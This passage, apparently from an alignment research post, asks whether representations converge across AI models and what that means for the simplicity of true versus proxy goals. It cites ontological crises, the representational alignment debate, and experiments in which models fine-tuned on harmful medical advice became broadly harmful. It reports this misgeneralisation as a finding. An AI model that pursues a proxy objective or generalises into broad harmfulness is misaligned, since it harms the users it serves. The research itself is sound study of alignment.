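Distances between states are the same in both networks, so they would get a perfect score on all of the similarity measures above. Yet, as before, true utility (x₁ + x₂) needs fewer features than the proxy (x₁) in one network and more in the other. A measure of simplicity that ignores rotations of the features would rank the two goals the same way in both networks. For instance, the Euclidean length of the weight vector is √2 for true utility and 1 for the proxy in either network.

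If different models had the same distances between features, some measures of simplicity would therefore be the same across models, but the evidence for convergence is weakest for distances. Having the same nearest neighbours fixes much less. For example, how hard it is to teach a model to give harmful medical advice without making it harmful in general depends on how much the directions for these two behaviours overlap. The two directions could be each other's nearest neighbours in two models, and the difficulty could still differ widely between them. Differences in detail may matter too, because an intended objective and its proxy are often closely related, like what people want and what they approve of.

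Translating a goal can also change its length. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that replaces its model of the world and has to translate its goal into the new model. Suppose U scores states of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to probabilities over the old states. The translated goal is to apply φ and then U, so a goal that was one word long in the old model can be as long as φ in the new one.

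### What would explain the agreement

The convergence researchers have found may come from shared training data and design choices rather than from the structure of the world. Most of the models learned from overlapping parts of the internet, and Koepke and colleagues think this alone is reason to expect agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build models that imitate human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across types of input but considers the Platonic explanation unmotivated.

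Buckner notes that engineers took the structure of many vision networks from discoveries about the visual cortex, and people chose and labelled many of the training pictures. Similarities between networks and brains may therefore be less independent evidence than they look, even though brains did not learn from the internet.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the learner, the data and the world independently:

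| What changes | If the world's structure explains the agreement | If shared design or data explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training objective | capable learners still agree | agreement falls |
| Source of the data, with no overlap in texts, pictures or labels | capable learners still agree | agreement falls if the data were responsible |
| Structure of an artificial world, with the same architecture | learned features follow the new structure | old features persist if the architecture was responsible |

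Some evidence bears on the first row. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simple linear network, the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs. In a small contrastive model, the distances learned under two different objectives matched in order but not in size. Their experiments on trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of the predictions, so these results don't establish what happens in large models.

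A more direct test would compare goals instead of features. Researchers could fine-tune several capable models, with different architectures and separate training data, on examples that fit two rules equally well, and see whether they all learn the same rule. Teney and colleagues got networks to favour either the digit or the photograph by changing the activation function. This is evidence against a universal ranking, but their networks were small, and a defender can say that only capable learners converge. Soligo and colleagues found that language models of many sizes learned to be harmful in general rather than only in medicine. Those models were all transformers with similar training data, so their agreement could come from a universal ranking or from the architecture and data they share. If very different models also learned the general rule, it would be much harder to attribute the ranking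 to one architecture or dataset, even though the ranking would favour the rule that people had not expected.
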